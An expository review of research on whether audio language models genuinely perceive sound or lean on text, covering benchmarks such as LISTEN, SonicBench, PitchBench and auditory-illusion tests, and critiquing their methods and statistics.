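A model can infer a speaker's feelings from the words or the voice, so one that recognises emotions well might only be transcribing the speech and judging the text. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark designed to separate the effects of words and voice. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips averaging 3.5 seconds. In some clips, actors read bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in angry, sad or happy voices. In others, the words and the voice agree, or they conflict because the speaker is being sarcastic.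 The last group has no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

The researchers tested six models, one of them on text only. The table shows the accuracy for two of these models, first with the recording alone and then with the recording and a transcript.

| Type of clip | Always choosing the commonest emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9 | 34.0 / 19.8 | 34.9 / 41.7 |
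| Words and voice agree | 26.5 | 36.6 / 38.6 | 37.6 / 40.2 |
| Words and voice conflict | 39.0 | 38.5 / 39.1 | 36.9 / 42.6 |
| No words | 32.6 | 22.7 / none | 15.7 / none |

With only the transcripts of the neutral sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, but this isn't an achievement. The correct answer in that test is always "neutral", and the model gave that answer almost every time. Chen and colleagues use a baseline that exposes this kind of score. They calculate the accuracy of a random guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does:

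$$E[\text{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here p is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and q is the share of questions for which that emotion is correct. The baseline for Gemini's 96.6% is also 96.6%.

Adding transcripts to recordings of neutral sentences cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though the transcripts contained no new words. The model apparently gave the written words more weight than the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcripts, however, and both models scored well above their random baselines of 11% to 13% with the recordings alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models largely transcribe rather than listen. That seems too strong for the neutral sentences, where the models clearly got some information from the voice. It fits the sarcastic clips better, since most scores on those were no better than always choosing the most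 common emotion.

The models also did poorly on laughs and sighs, though part of the difficulty may come from the labels. People can disagree about which emotion a sigh expresses, so the best achievable score is probably well below 100%.

### A false description beside the recording

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more direct conflict. Its benchmark, MCR-BENCH, has 3,000 clips of everyday sounds, emotional speech and wordless vocal sounds. The model receives each clip with a written description that may be true, false or irrelevant. The prompt includes a warning that the description may be inaccurate.

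Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5% of the questions about everyday sounds correctly using the recording alone, but 1.5% when given a false description. Its score fell from 85.4% to 11.8% on vocal sounds and from 41.8% to zero on emotions. Audio Flamingo 2 was the least affected on everyday sounds, where it fell from 68.0% to 35.3%, but it dropped to 1.3% on vocal sounds. All seven models in the results are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

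Qwen2-Audio had answered most of the same questions correctly before the false description was added, so it must have had the information and then followed the text instead. This is still a failure of robust perception, since a false sentence doesn't change what is in the recording. But it may reflect how much weight the model gives to what users tell it, as well as how it handles sound. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether text changes an answer at all and which source a model follows when instructed to follow the audio. Wang and colleagues tried such an instruction on Qwen2-Audio, but it raised the score on everyday sounds from 1.5% to only 1.8%, so deference to the user probably isn't the main explanation.

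Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on Qwen2-Audio's internal vectors to see whether the model detects the conflict internally. The best classifier distinguished true descriptions from false ones with 98.0% accuracy, which they take to mean that the model recognises the inconsistency but fails to act on it. But the classifier might have used only the text. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, following an example in which the true statement was "There are people speaking" and the false one was "There are no people speaking". If the false descriptions contain more negatives, a classifier could identify them without any information about the sound. Repeating the experiment without the audio would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

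Training on conflicting examples helped more than instructions did. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 such examples from two tasks raised its accuracy with false descriptions to 42.1% on everyday sounds and 43.8% on emotional speech. On vocal sounds, which were not in the fine-tuning data, accuracy rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%. The model had apparently learned to rely less on descriptions in the two tasks it was trained on, rather than to check descriptions against recordings in general. Its accuracy with true descriptions of emotions also fell, from 100% to 60.6%.

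### Tasks where words are little help

If models depend heavily on language, they should do worse on tasks where language can't help. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 5,306 items covering 32 abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. The models averaged 56% on tasks that call for general knowledge and 44% on those that test auditory processing.

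Within auditory processing, the models also tended to score higher on tasks that Jin and colleagues describe as language-supported, such as understanding distorted speech, where knowledge of words can fill in what the model fails to hear. Median scores on these tasks ranged from 56% to 74%. On purely perceptual tasks, such as following a rhythm or naming a pitch, they ranged from 31% to 42%, and the median for locating a sound was 28%. The pattern held for 18 of the 26 models.

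This fits the idea that much of the models' performance comes from text, but it is weaker evidence than a no-audio test. The two groups contain different tasks, and naming a pitch, which is hard for most people too, may simply be harder than understanding distorted speech. Jin and colleagues also class musical discrimination as language-supported, which isn't an obvious choice. A comparison between two memory tasks is more striking, though it has some of the same weaknesses. Two Gemini models scored 100% on a test of short-term memory for speech, while no model scored above 60% on memory for other sounds.

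The researchers also compared the models with 24 people on a subset of 640 items, 20 for each ability. Two to five people answered each item. Ranked among the models, the people came seventh overall, first on auditory processing, 13th on memory and 18th on reasoning. With so few items and participants, the exact ranks could easily change, but the contrast between hearing and reasoning is large. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 62% on the full set of auditory processing tasks and 83% on reasoning.

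One odd result may be due to memorisation. On questions about machine sounds, most models scored between 23% and 48%, where guessing would give 33%. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small model that did poorly on many other tasks, scored 97%. Jin and colleagues suspect it was trained on data from the same source. That is plausible, but the model could also have used a pattern in the questions or answer options. Rerunning the questions without the recordings would be a quick way to check.

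### Making questions that need the sound

The simplest remedy is to delete any question that models can answer without audio. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* applied this idea to 571,000 questions. It classed a question as weakly dependent on audio if more than half of the models tested answered it correctly when silence replaced the audio. This group contained 54.8% of the questions.

Zang and colleagues revised MuChoMusic, a benchmark of 1,187 questions about music, by keeping the questions and changing the wrong answers. On the original version, eight of the 11 text-only models they tried scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. OpenMU, an audio-language model, did worse than the text-only model it was built from. One question asks which instrument starts the piece and offers "synthesizer", "rueful tune", "acoustic guitar" and "vocals". A text-only Llama model correctly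 chose the guitar, on the grounds that a rueful tune isn't an instrument and songs often start with a guitar.

To replace such options, the researchers had a language model write many plausible wrong answers for each question. A small text-only model then estimated how likely each option was, and they kept the wrong answers that it found most tempting. They measure the result with a perceptual index, the share of the text-only model's probability that goes to wrong options:

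$$\text{PI} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}(\text{wrong options})}{p_{\text{text}}(\text{all options})}$$

A model with no preference among four options would have an index of 0.75. MuChoMusic's average was 0.427, so the text-only model gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. With the new options, the average index rose to 0.861. Text-only models fell to near chance, as did audio-language models when the researchers replaced the music with noise.

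But an index above 0.75 means that the wording now points away from the right answer. A model that sensibly combines what it hears with what it knows about music would lose marks for doing so. The new answer options also can't fix a bad question. In two cases, the official answer is "Not specified in the description", although the model never receives a description.

Other benchmarks build the check into how they choose questions. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), which uses long recordings, gives a model only the transcript and, for most types of sound question, discards any that the model answers correctly. *VoxMem* (2026) requires a second version of the audio without the relevant cue, and keeps a question only if it cannot be answered from that version. This is a more precise test than removing all the audio, because it checks that the answer depends on the intended property of the sound. *AuDiR*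 (2026) has only 201 questions and reports a no-audio score for the whole set. It also has a version in which text tells the model what is in the recording. If a model fails with the audio but succeeds with that text, the problem is probably its perception rather than its reasoning.

The largest recent trial of filtered questions was part of DCASE 2026, an annual sound analysis competition. In *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 3,000 questions that passed four filters. They discarded a question if more than one model answered it correctly with silent audio, if a model given silent audio assigned the correct option the highest probability, or if a text-only model could answer it. People then checked the remaining questions against the recordings. The best of 36 entries scored 58.3% and the median was 50.9%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

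The second filter creates a clue of its own. If the correct answer is never the option that looks most probable from the text, a system can rule that option out and guess among the other three, which raises its expected score from 25% to 33% without any listening. Many teams trained on questions selected in a similar way, so their systems could have learned to do this. He and colleagues don't report the entries' scores without audio, which would show whether they did. Ruling out one option couldn't produce a score of 58% by itself, though, so the best systems must have got a good deal from the audio.

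All 36 entries missed the same 233 questions. Independent guessers would almost never do this, so the systems must share some weakness, unless the official answers are wrong. All the entries used one or more of just six base models, which makes shared weaknesses likely. Most of the leading entries used MOSS-Audio or Qwen3-Omni. MOSS-Audio's technical report came out in June 2026, so this is one of the few audio-dependence tests to include a recent model. The competition allowed only open models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the commercial models released since then.

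## Testing perception with sounds made to order

Removing the audio can show that a model needs the recording, but not which part it uses. Suppose a model correctly labels a dog as close to the microphone. It may have compared the direct sound with the echoes, relied on the volume, or recognised a phone video and associated such videos with nearby dogs. In clips collected online, these cues tend to occur together.

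A tester who makes the sounds can change one property and keep the rest fixed. For example, two flute notes can be identical except that one is at 440 Hz and the other is a semitone higher, at 466 Hz. The tester plays them in one order, then in the other, and asks each time which note is higher. A model that always answers "the second" gets one of the two right. The tester also knows the correct answers in advance, without relying on anyone's labels. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses generated notes to test pitch partly for this reason. A program can also cover every pitch and instrument evenly.

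The size of the difference matters too. Musicians measure small differences in pitch in cents, or hundredths of a semitone:

$$\text{cents} = 1200\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{f_2}{f_1}\right)$$

Typical adults can tell two pure tones apart when they differ by 10 to 20 cents, roughly the difference between 440 and 445 Hz. A model that fails at 5 cents may have the same limits as a person, but a failure at 100 cents needs another explanation.

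### Twelve properties and two kinds of question

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 12 properties of sound, with 200 items for each. Half are recognition items, in which the model hears a four-second clip and must put it in one of two categories, such as high or low. The other half are comparison items, in which it hears two clips separated by half a second of silence and must pick, for example, the louder one. Every question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

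The differences should be obvious to a person. Pitches differ by a semitone. Loudness differs by at least 2 to 3 decibels, and people can detect a difference of 0.5 to 1. Durations differ by 30–50%, and people need a difference of only 10–15%. For direction, the model only has to say whether a sound comes from in front or behind. Expert annotators listened to every item and rejected any in which the difference wasn't clear.

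The sounds are less tightly controlled than in the flute example, because few are made from scratch. The single notes come from NSynth, the rain and fire from a collection of everyday sounds, and the clips for direction and distance from recordings made in real rooms. For several properties, the software selected existing clips by their measured values instead of altering one clip. Sun and colleagues removed pairs that differed systematically in other ways, but this is less certain to work than building pairs that can differ only in the property being tested.

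Some of the recognition questions also use strange cutoffs. One includes the rule "Pitch is high if above 65, otherwise low" without giving a unit, though 65 is presumably a MIDI note, the F above middle C. Another sets the boundary between loud and soft at −15 on a scale used in broadcasting. Few people could apply these numbers directly, but someone who ignored them and judged whether the sound seemed high or loud could probably do quite well.

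### People at 91%, the median model at 52%

Three people answered a sample of 240 items, listening to each clip three times, and averaged 91%. Of the 36 systems, all from 2025 or earlier, Qwen3-Omni scored highest at 72%, and the median was about 52%. Over 2,400 items, random guessing usually scores within two points of 50%, so about half of the systems did no better than guessing. The four lowest scores, between 3% and 34%, are mostly due to models not answering "A" or "B", which counted as wrong.

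The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 11 of the properties, with both kinds of question combined. Qwen3-Omni scored 82% on the twelfth, counting repeated events.

| Property | People | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (such as rain or fire) | 100 | 99 | 94 | 50 |
| Brightness (share of high frequencies) | 93 | 88 | 79 | 50 |
| Pitch | 93 | 87 | 77 | 48 |
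| Duration | 92 | 77 | 68 | 47 |
| Loudness | 87 | 75 | 63 | 50 |
| Timbre (which instrument) | 97 | 73 | 75 | 50 |
| Reverberation (echoing or dry) | 100 | 68 | 55 | 50 |
| Tempo | 87 | 65 | 59 | 51 |
| Velocity (how hard a note was struck) | 83 | 57 | 57 | 50 |
| Direction (in front or behind) | 83 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| Distance (near or far) | 80 | 51 | 51 | 50 |

Texture was easiest for most of the better models. One of the paper's tables swaps the labels for texture and timbre, but the near-perfect scores more likely belong to texture, because a model can name sounds like rain and fire without analysing their properties. No system scored above 60% on velocity, direction or distance. People also found these three the hardest, but still got at least 80% right.

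SALMONN, an older audio-language model, got exactly 50 of 100 recognition items right on 11 of the 12 properties. Guessing at random would almost never produce this result, since a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses only 8% of the time. SALMONN probably gave the same letter every time. Its score is therefore very weak evidence about what it can hear, because a model that perceives pitch perfectly but always answers "A" would also get 50%.

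### No advantage from hearing two sounds together

People usually find it easier to say which of two sounds is louder than to say how loud one sound is. The three listeners scored 95% on comparisons and 88% on recognition. The models showed no such advantage. Qwen3-Omni scored 71% on comparisons and 74% on recognition, and Kimi-Audio, another of the better models, scored 64% and 70%.

Results vary a lot by property. Qwen3-Omni was 83% accurate at telling whether a single clip had reverberation, but 52% accurate when it had to choose between two clips. For loudness, it scored higher on comparisons (80%) than on single clips (70%). Sun and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to recognise some properties during training without being able to use that knowledge in a comparison.

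They also cite a correlation of 0.97 between the models' scores on the two kinds of question. This is weaker support than it seems, because the correlation would be the same if every model had scored seven points higher on comparisons, as people did. The evidence that the models lack this advantage comes from their average scores.

*PitchBench* reports a similar result with newer models and generated notes. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named 91.6% of single notes, and when asked to list all the notes in a sequence, it scored 86.5% on a measure that gives partial credit. But it picked the higher of two notes only 72.7% of the time, whereas a conventional pitch-detection program managed 98.5%. Anyone who can name two notes can work out which is higher, so the model seems not to use what it can report when asked differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 14.9% of single notes but picked the higher of two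 71.2% of the time, which is more like an ordinary listener, who can't name a note but can compare two.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't help much in SonicBench. Of the three models that could write out their reasoning before answering, Audio Flamingo 3 stayed at 49%, R1-AQA fell from 55% to 52%, and MiMo-Audio rose from 59% to 64%. About two points of MiMo-Audio's five-point gain came from counting, where, without reasoning, it chose "A" over 90% of the time even when the researchers reversed the options. Reasoning reduced this bias towards "A", so part of the improvement had little to do with hearing.

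Sun and colleagues give an example of why reasoning is of limited use. MiMo-Audio had to decide whether a sound was longer than 2.4 seconds. It wrote that "by listening and timing" it could tell that the sound lasted about 2.5 seconds, and correctly reasoned that 2.5 is more than 2.4, but the sound was actually shorter than 2.4 seconds. In another example, the model chose the right clip when it answered directly, but changed to the wrong one after writing a false description of the echoes.

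### What the encoders keep

A model can fail because its encoder loses the relevant information or because the later parts don't use it. To find out which, Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders of eight models. Each probe used the average of the encoder's vectors over the whole clip to predict which of the two answers was correct. They trained a separate probe for each property and each kind of question on 50 of the 100 items and tested it on the other 50.

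Probes on the encoders averaged between 63% and 69%, while most complete models scored closer to 50%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture the physical cues and that the main problem lies in the adapter and the text backbone.

An accuracy of 60% or more sounds better than it is. Suppose a probe knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses the rest. Its accuracy a is then

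$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2a - 1$$

The probe would score 65% if it identified the right answer for only 30% of the items and guessed on the rest. By the same calculation, the human listeners' 91% corresponds to 82%. Individual results are also uncertain, because random guessing gets at least 30 of 50 items right about one time in ten, so a few of the 24 probes for each encoder would reach 60% by luck. The averages, taken over 1,200 test items, are clearly above chance, but they combine some excellent results with others close to guessing.

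The table shows these results separately for three models. Each cell gives the accuracy of the probe on the encoder from the trained model, followed by the accuracy of the complete model.

| Property | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation, recognition | 98 / 50 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 83 |
| Duration, recognition | 100 / 50 | 100 / 75 | 94 / 80 |
| Brightness, recognition | 98 / 49 | 94 / 81 | 88 / 83 |
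| Pitch, recognition | 96 / 52 | 90 / 87 | 94 / 90 |
| Direction, recognition | 76 / 48 | 76 / 44 | 74 / 49 |
| Distance, recognition | 62 / 52 | 60 / 48 | 60 / 42 |
| All 12, recognition | 75 / 52 | 74 / 70 | 75 / 74 |
| All 12, comparison | 58 / 52 | 64 / 64 | 53 / 71 |

The evidence that Qwen2-Audio loses information after the encoder is very strong for the first four properties. Its encoder clearly distinguishes echoing sounds from dry ones, but its answers don't reflect this at all. Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni seem to lose much less after the encoder. Even the encoders carry only faint information about distance, so blaming the later parts of the model isn't justified for that property.

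The comparison is also unequal, because each probe trained on 50 labelled items from the test, while the complete models were given no examples. A probe could therefore learn the cut-off of 65 for pitch from its training items, whereas a model had to interpret the instruction. A probe could also learn a shortcut. If the clips from behind the microphone were recorded in different sessions from those in front, the probe might reach 76% on direction by recognising the room. The training and test halves come from the same pool of items, so this is an in-distribution test.

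The probes did worse on comparisons than on recognition, from which Sun and colleagues infer that the encoders themselves are poor at relating two sounds. But the design of the probe could produce the same result. The probe computes

$$s = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot h_t$$

where h is the encoder's vector at each of T moments, w is a list of weights, and the sign of s determines the answer. If each vector described only the sound at its own moment, a high note followed by a low one would give the same vectors as a low note followed by a high one, in a different order. The sum would be identical, and the probe couldn't tell which note came first. It can succeed only if the encoder also records position or mixes information from the two clips.

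The probe can miss information that an encoder contains. On brightness comparisons, the probe of Qwen3-Omni's encoder scored 52%, while the complete model scored 92%. The model can only have got that information from its encoder, so a low probe score is weak evidence of what an encoder contains. High scores are more informative. They support the conclusion, narrower than the paper's, that several encoders preserve pitch, brightness, duration and reverberation in a single clip very well, and that some of the models built on them don't use this information.

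### Sounds that people hear wrongly

Human hearing and physical measurement give the same answer in SonicBench but different answers for an illusion, so illusions can test whether a model hears as people do or only measures the signal. For example, when a computer plays tones at 400, 600 and 800 Hz together, the combined wave repeats 200 times a second, and people typically hear a pitch of 200 Hz although the sound has no energy at that frequency. This effect, called the missing fundamental, also lets people hear the pitch of a low voice over a telephone line that removes its lowest frequencies.

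Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, collected ten illusions. They attribute three, including the missing fundamental, mainly to acoustics and the workings of the ear. The other seven also depend on what a listener knows or expects. In phonemic restoration, for instance, people hear a word as complete even though noise has replaced part of it. In the speech-to-song illusion, a spoken phrase begins to sound sung after several repetitions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the division isn't strict.

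The full benchmark has 10,385 illusion clips and 4,444 matched control clips that shouldn't cause the illusion. The human answers came from twenty people with absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference. Such listeners are unusual, but using them reduces the risk of mistaking an error in naming a note for an illusion. The researchers kept only the illusion clips that worked on these listeners, so people score 100% by definition.

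Ten models answered multiple-choice questions about the clips. Kim and colleagues score each model by taking the share of its answers that match human hearing and subtracting the share that match the physical signal. The score is 1 for people and negative for a model that mostly reports the signal. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.48 on the acoustic illusions and 0.39 on those that involve knowledge. Kimi-Audio scored −0.75 and 0.26. Kim and colleagues suggest that these models seem more human on the second group because of what they have learned about language and music.

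That may be right, but constant answers could also explain much of it. The next table gives the percentage of illusion clips on which each model matched people, followed by its accuracy on the controls.

| Answers from | Acoustic illusions | Illusions that also involve knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 43.6 / 45.0 |
| Always the commonest illusion answer | 100 / 11.0 | 74.4 / 60.7 |
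| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58.4 / 40.4 | 59.8 / 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1 / 73.7 | 70.7 / 53.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 12.4 / 78.2 | 54.0 / 62.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.8 / 72.7 | 33.5 / 64.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio, reworded prompt | 0 / 100 | 4.7 / 38.3 |

On the illusions that involve knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse in both respects than a program that always gives the most common illusion answer, so its 70.7% is poor evidence that it experiences anything like the illusion. On the acoustic illusions, the same program gets only 11% of the controls right. These questions have two options, so a program that always gave the opposite answer would get 89% of the controls right and would also match the physical signal on every illusion clip. The controls are therefore much more useful for detecting a model that always reports the illusion than one that always denies it.

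Rewording the question changed Qwen2-Audio's results more than switching models usually would. With the new prompt, it matched the physical signal on every acoustic illusion and got all the controls for those illusions right, which it couldn't have done by always giving the same answer. But its accuracy on the other controls fell from 64.2% to 38.3%.

A model that correctly reports no energy at 200 Hz is working like a spectrum analyser, and whether this is a fault depends on the question. An engineer looking for interference wants to know which frequencies are present, but a music teacher who asks what note a sound makes wants the pitch people hear, so "no 200 Hz tone" would be the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues make the same point about applications, so they treat their index as a description rather than a score to maximise. A model can therefore fail to share an illusion and still have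 robust perception of the physical signal, but its good score on ordinary recordings then doesn't show that it processes them as human hearing does.

### Are artificial sounds a fair test?

One objection to all these tests is that the models have rarely trained on anything like them. People don't often write captions saying which of two isolated notes is brighter. A model that fails may lack practice with the sounds or the question, and could still perceive a barking dog or a siren well enough.

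Unfamiliar sounds probably aren't the whole explanation. Audio Flamingo 3 trained on notes from NSynth, a fact Dong and colleagues used in their membership tests, yet it scored 48–50% on the five SonicBench properties taken from that collection. In *PitchBench*, Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named over 90% of single notes from a set of sources that included plain sine and square waves, which it couldn't have done if it were unable to process artificial tones. The high probe scores support the same conclusion, since encoders can't preserve the pitch of a sound they fail to register.

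Older research on speech recognisers also suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't make a network fail. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, cut speech into short pieces and played each piece backwards. People still understand such speech when the pieces are up to about 50 milliseconds long, and the recognisers followed a similar pattern without special training. But the recognisers failed on another distortion equally unfamiliar to people. People struggle to follow speech that a computer has sped up to two or three times its normal rate. Their comprehension recovers when short silences between the pieces restore the original pace, but every recogniser got steadily worse as the silences grew longer. Adolfi and colleagues argue that more training wouldn't fix this, but they didn't test the claim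 by training a recogniser on such speech.

Robust perception, in the sense used here, requires answers that stay correct for unfamiliar sounds. A model that loses track of pitch because the notes are unfamiliar therefore lacks it, even if the failure comes from missing training.

The unfamiliar question format is a more serious problem. Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026), in *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, played eight famous tunes, such as "Happy Birthday", to 21 models as plain sine waves with notes of equal length. When the models had only a list of titles to choose from, most got one of the eight right, the score expected from guessing, and none got more than three. The researchers then put a labelled recording of each tune in the prompt. Seven models passed their test at one or more settings, and two Gemini Pro models came close to 100%. The networks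 hadn't changed, so the first result had badly underestimated their ability to identify these sounds.

The examples may have taught the models to match melodies within the prompt instead of helping them recognise tunes they already knew. The test tunes began on the third or fourth note, so the models couldn't match identical files, but they did best when the test notes were about as long as those in the examples. When Abbood and colleagues changed the speed of the examples, the best speed for recognition changed with it. People, by contrast, recognise a tune across a fairly stable range of speeds. Replacing the titles with neutral codes also raised accuracy, which suggests that the titles had been biasing the answers. Even with examples, 14 of the 21 models didn't pass.

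Sun and colleagues can reply that people found SonicBench easy, presumably without ever having practised sorting notes at a cut-off of 65. This shows that the differences are audible and that people can understand the questions, but not that the models had an equal chance, because adults have years of experience in comparing sounds and following odd instructions. The probes help to locate the failure, but they can't distinguish a model that never learned to connect its encoder's information with the word "brighter" from one whose adapter had destroyed that information.

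Researchers could separate these explanations by training the complete model's adapter and text backbone on the same 50 labelled items as the probe, then testing the model on the other 50. If its accuracy on pitch rose to the probe's level, the model had mainly lacked practice with the task. They would also need to test it on new instruments and differently worded questions, since 50 examples could instead teach it a shortcut. Sun and colleagues didn't try this, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the best model's 72% and people's 91% is a failure to perceive.

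## Repeated sounds and the problem of counting them

One second of a ticking clock is enough for a model to identify it, while counting the ticks requires the model to separate each one from the next and keep a running total until the recording ends. If the model misses one tick, it can still identify the clock from the others, but its count will be wrong.

The way a text backbone reads audio vectors makes counting harder still. In a step called attention, the network takes a weighted average of the vectors, with weights that add up to one. Suppose a ten-second clip becomes 250 vectors, of which k contain a tick, and each tick gets 50 times the weight of a silent vector. The ticks' share of the total weight is then

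$$w(k) = \frac{50k}{50k + (250-k)}$$

The share rises from 0.51 with five ticks to 0.55 with six, but only from 0.813 with 20 ticks to 0.821 with 21. The average looks like a tick in every case, so the sound is easy to name, but each extra tick changes the share less and is therefore harder to detect. Real networks repeat this step many times and also encode positions, so they can count better than this simplified version.

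### Losing count when the words are already separate

Text-to-speech systems are useful for testing how well a model keeps a running total, because the input text already separates the repeats. If someone types "very" twelve times, the system only has to say the word twelve times.

These systems often get the number of repeats wrong, but a sentence with twelve repeats is also longer than usual, and the length could be the cause. In *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of length. They wrote sentences such as "The dog was very big and it ran across the field", with up to 32 copies of "very". Each sentence had a control with the same number of words, in which "quite", "really", "truly" and five similar words took turns replacing the copies. If length were the problem, systems should do equally badly on both versions.

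With up to four copies, results were about the same for the controls and the repeated sentences. With six or more, the six main systems gave the right number of words in 94.3% of the controls and 18.2% of the repeated sentences. Their success rate on repeated sentences fell from 40.5% with six copies to 6.8% with 32. The table shows the percentage with exactly the right count for six or more copies. The last three systems in it were tested in addition to the main six.

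| System | Repeated word | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B | 13.3 | 91.5 |
| Llasa-3B | 16.9 | 94.1 |
| Llasa-8B | 11.8 | 93.2 |
| XTTS-v2 | 16.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | 7.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-TTS-1.7B | 38.9 | 98.9 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 28.9 | 93.3 |
| F5-TTS | 25.6 | 85.6 |
| VITS | 65.6 | 58.9 |

Most errors were undercounts, although many systems also got stuck in a loop and produced too many copies. The median output from four of the systems had 25 copies when the researchers asked for 48, but only 17 when they asked for 128. With different words, the median rose from 46 to 66.5.

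VITS, the only system without the problem, assigns a separate duration to each piece of the text, so every "very" has its own place. F5-TTS predicts only the total length of the speech. Giving it the correct total raised its success rate from 43.3% to 76.7% for fewer than twelve copies but made no difference for twelve or more. The comparison with VITS is slightly awkward because VITS also did poorly on the controls.

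Borodin and colleagues also varied the number of different words repeated in rotation. Success rose from 10.4% with one word to 47.9% with two, 73.6% with four and 93.1% with eight. With two alternating words, no word follows itself, so the failures aren't limited to back-to-back copies of the same word. Putting a comma or "and" between the copies didn't help. Shuffling the words hardly helped on average either, so the cause could be the small number of different words more than their regular order.

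The repeated sentences were more predictable than the controls to two text-only language models in most pairs, even though they may look stranger. That makes simple unfamiliarity a less likely explanation, though it is little evidence of how often long runs of a word occur in recorded speech. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the main systems' outputs, for instance when the recogniser used for scoring couldn't transcribe the control words. Without exclusions, the gap falls from 76 percentage points to 62.

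Even when the speech was wrong, a linear probe could partly recover the requested count from the systems' internal vectors (a median R² of 0.48, where 1 is perfect).

### The recogniser that dropped the repeats

To score thousands of recordings, the researchers needed software to count the words. Speech recognisers can have trouble with repetition too, so the researchers tested Whisper large-v3 on speech with a known count. They took 27 short clips from the six main systems, made 4, 8, 16 or 32 copies of each, and joined the copies with quarter-second silences.

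Whisper returned a transcript for only 48 of the 108 recordings. In those, it found a median of 0.25 of the true number of words. In an earlier, smaller version of the audit, every recording with 16 or 32 copies came back empty. Borodin and colleagues treat empty transcripts as missing data rather than counts of zero, and leave them out of the 0.25. A second recogniser, based on the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0, found a median of 1.00 of the true number across all 108 recordings.

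The two recognisers produce text differently. Whisper writes its transcript a piece at a time, and each choice depends on both the audio and the text so far. Its training therefore gives it expectations about how sentences continue. After several copies of "very", it has to choose between writing another and moving on. The choice works roughly like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{repeat})}{P(\text{stop})} \approx \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{audio}\mid\text{repeat})}{P(\text{audio}\mid\text{stop})}}_{\text{evidence from the sound}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{repeat}\mid\text{text so far})}{P(\text{stop}\mid\text{text so far})}}_{\text{learned expectation}}$$

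If the sound favours another "very" by 20 to 1, but long runs are so rare in transcripts that the text favours stopping by 100 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of stopping. These numbers are invented, and Whisper doesn't calculate the two parts separately, but the example shows how a strong expectation can override clear audio. Once the transcript ends, the remaining repetitions are lost.

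The other recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, has no such step. It assigns a letter, a space or a blank to each short slice of audio, then merges neighbouring slices with the same letter. A twelfth "very" produces much the same letters as the first. The model combines information from across the clip before assigning letters, so Borodin and colleagues overstate the point when they describe these decisions as purely local. But the decisions don't depend on the words the model has already output.

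The audit somewhat favours this recogniser because the researchers kept only the 27 of 36 clips in which it had found the target word exactly once. This removed clips that it couldn't transcribe, but not those that Whisper couldn't.

Whisper's results on the synthesisers' own speech are also hard to reconcile with the audit. When the researchers used it to score that speech, it found the exact count in 17.1% of the repeated sentences and 92.9% of the controls, almost the same as the other recogniser's 18.2% and 94.3%. A recogniser that misses three quarters of all repeats should hardly ever find the exact count. Whisper may handle a word repeated within one sentence much better than copies of a clip pasted together. The agreement between the recognisers supports the main experiment, since the gap between repeated sentences and controls doesn't depend on which one is used, but the audit's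 figure of 0.25 may not apply to repeated speech in general.

If the explanation based on expectations is right, the fault lies in Whisper's decoder, which writes the text. Audio-language models that use Whisper's encoder replace the decoder with their own text backbone, but that backbone has also learned expectations and could leave out repeated sounds in the same way.

### Counting knocks, barks and questions

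SonicBench's counting items use clips that repeat a sound, such as an animal call, from one to six or seven times. People answered every item in their sample correctly, while Qwen3-Omni scored 82%, Kimi-Audio 74%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% and Audio Flamingo 3 46%. Random guessing would give 50%.

Qwen3-Omni's 82% combines 99% on single clips with 65% on comparing the counts in two clips. Accurate counts would have been enough to answer every comparison, so the model may have used something less exact than a count for the single clips. Sun and colleagues made the clips by copying a segment of audio, so each extra event adds more sound, and a model could answer many of the single-clip questions by estimating how much of the clip is filled with sound. However, Kimi-Audio scored higher on comparisons (79%) than on single clips (69%), so comparisons aren't harder for every model.

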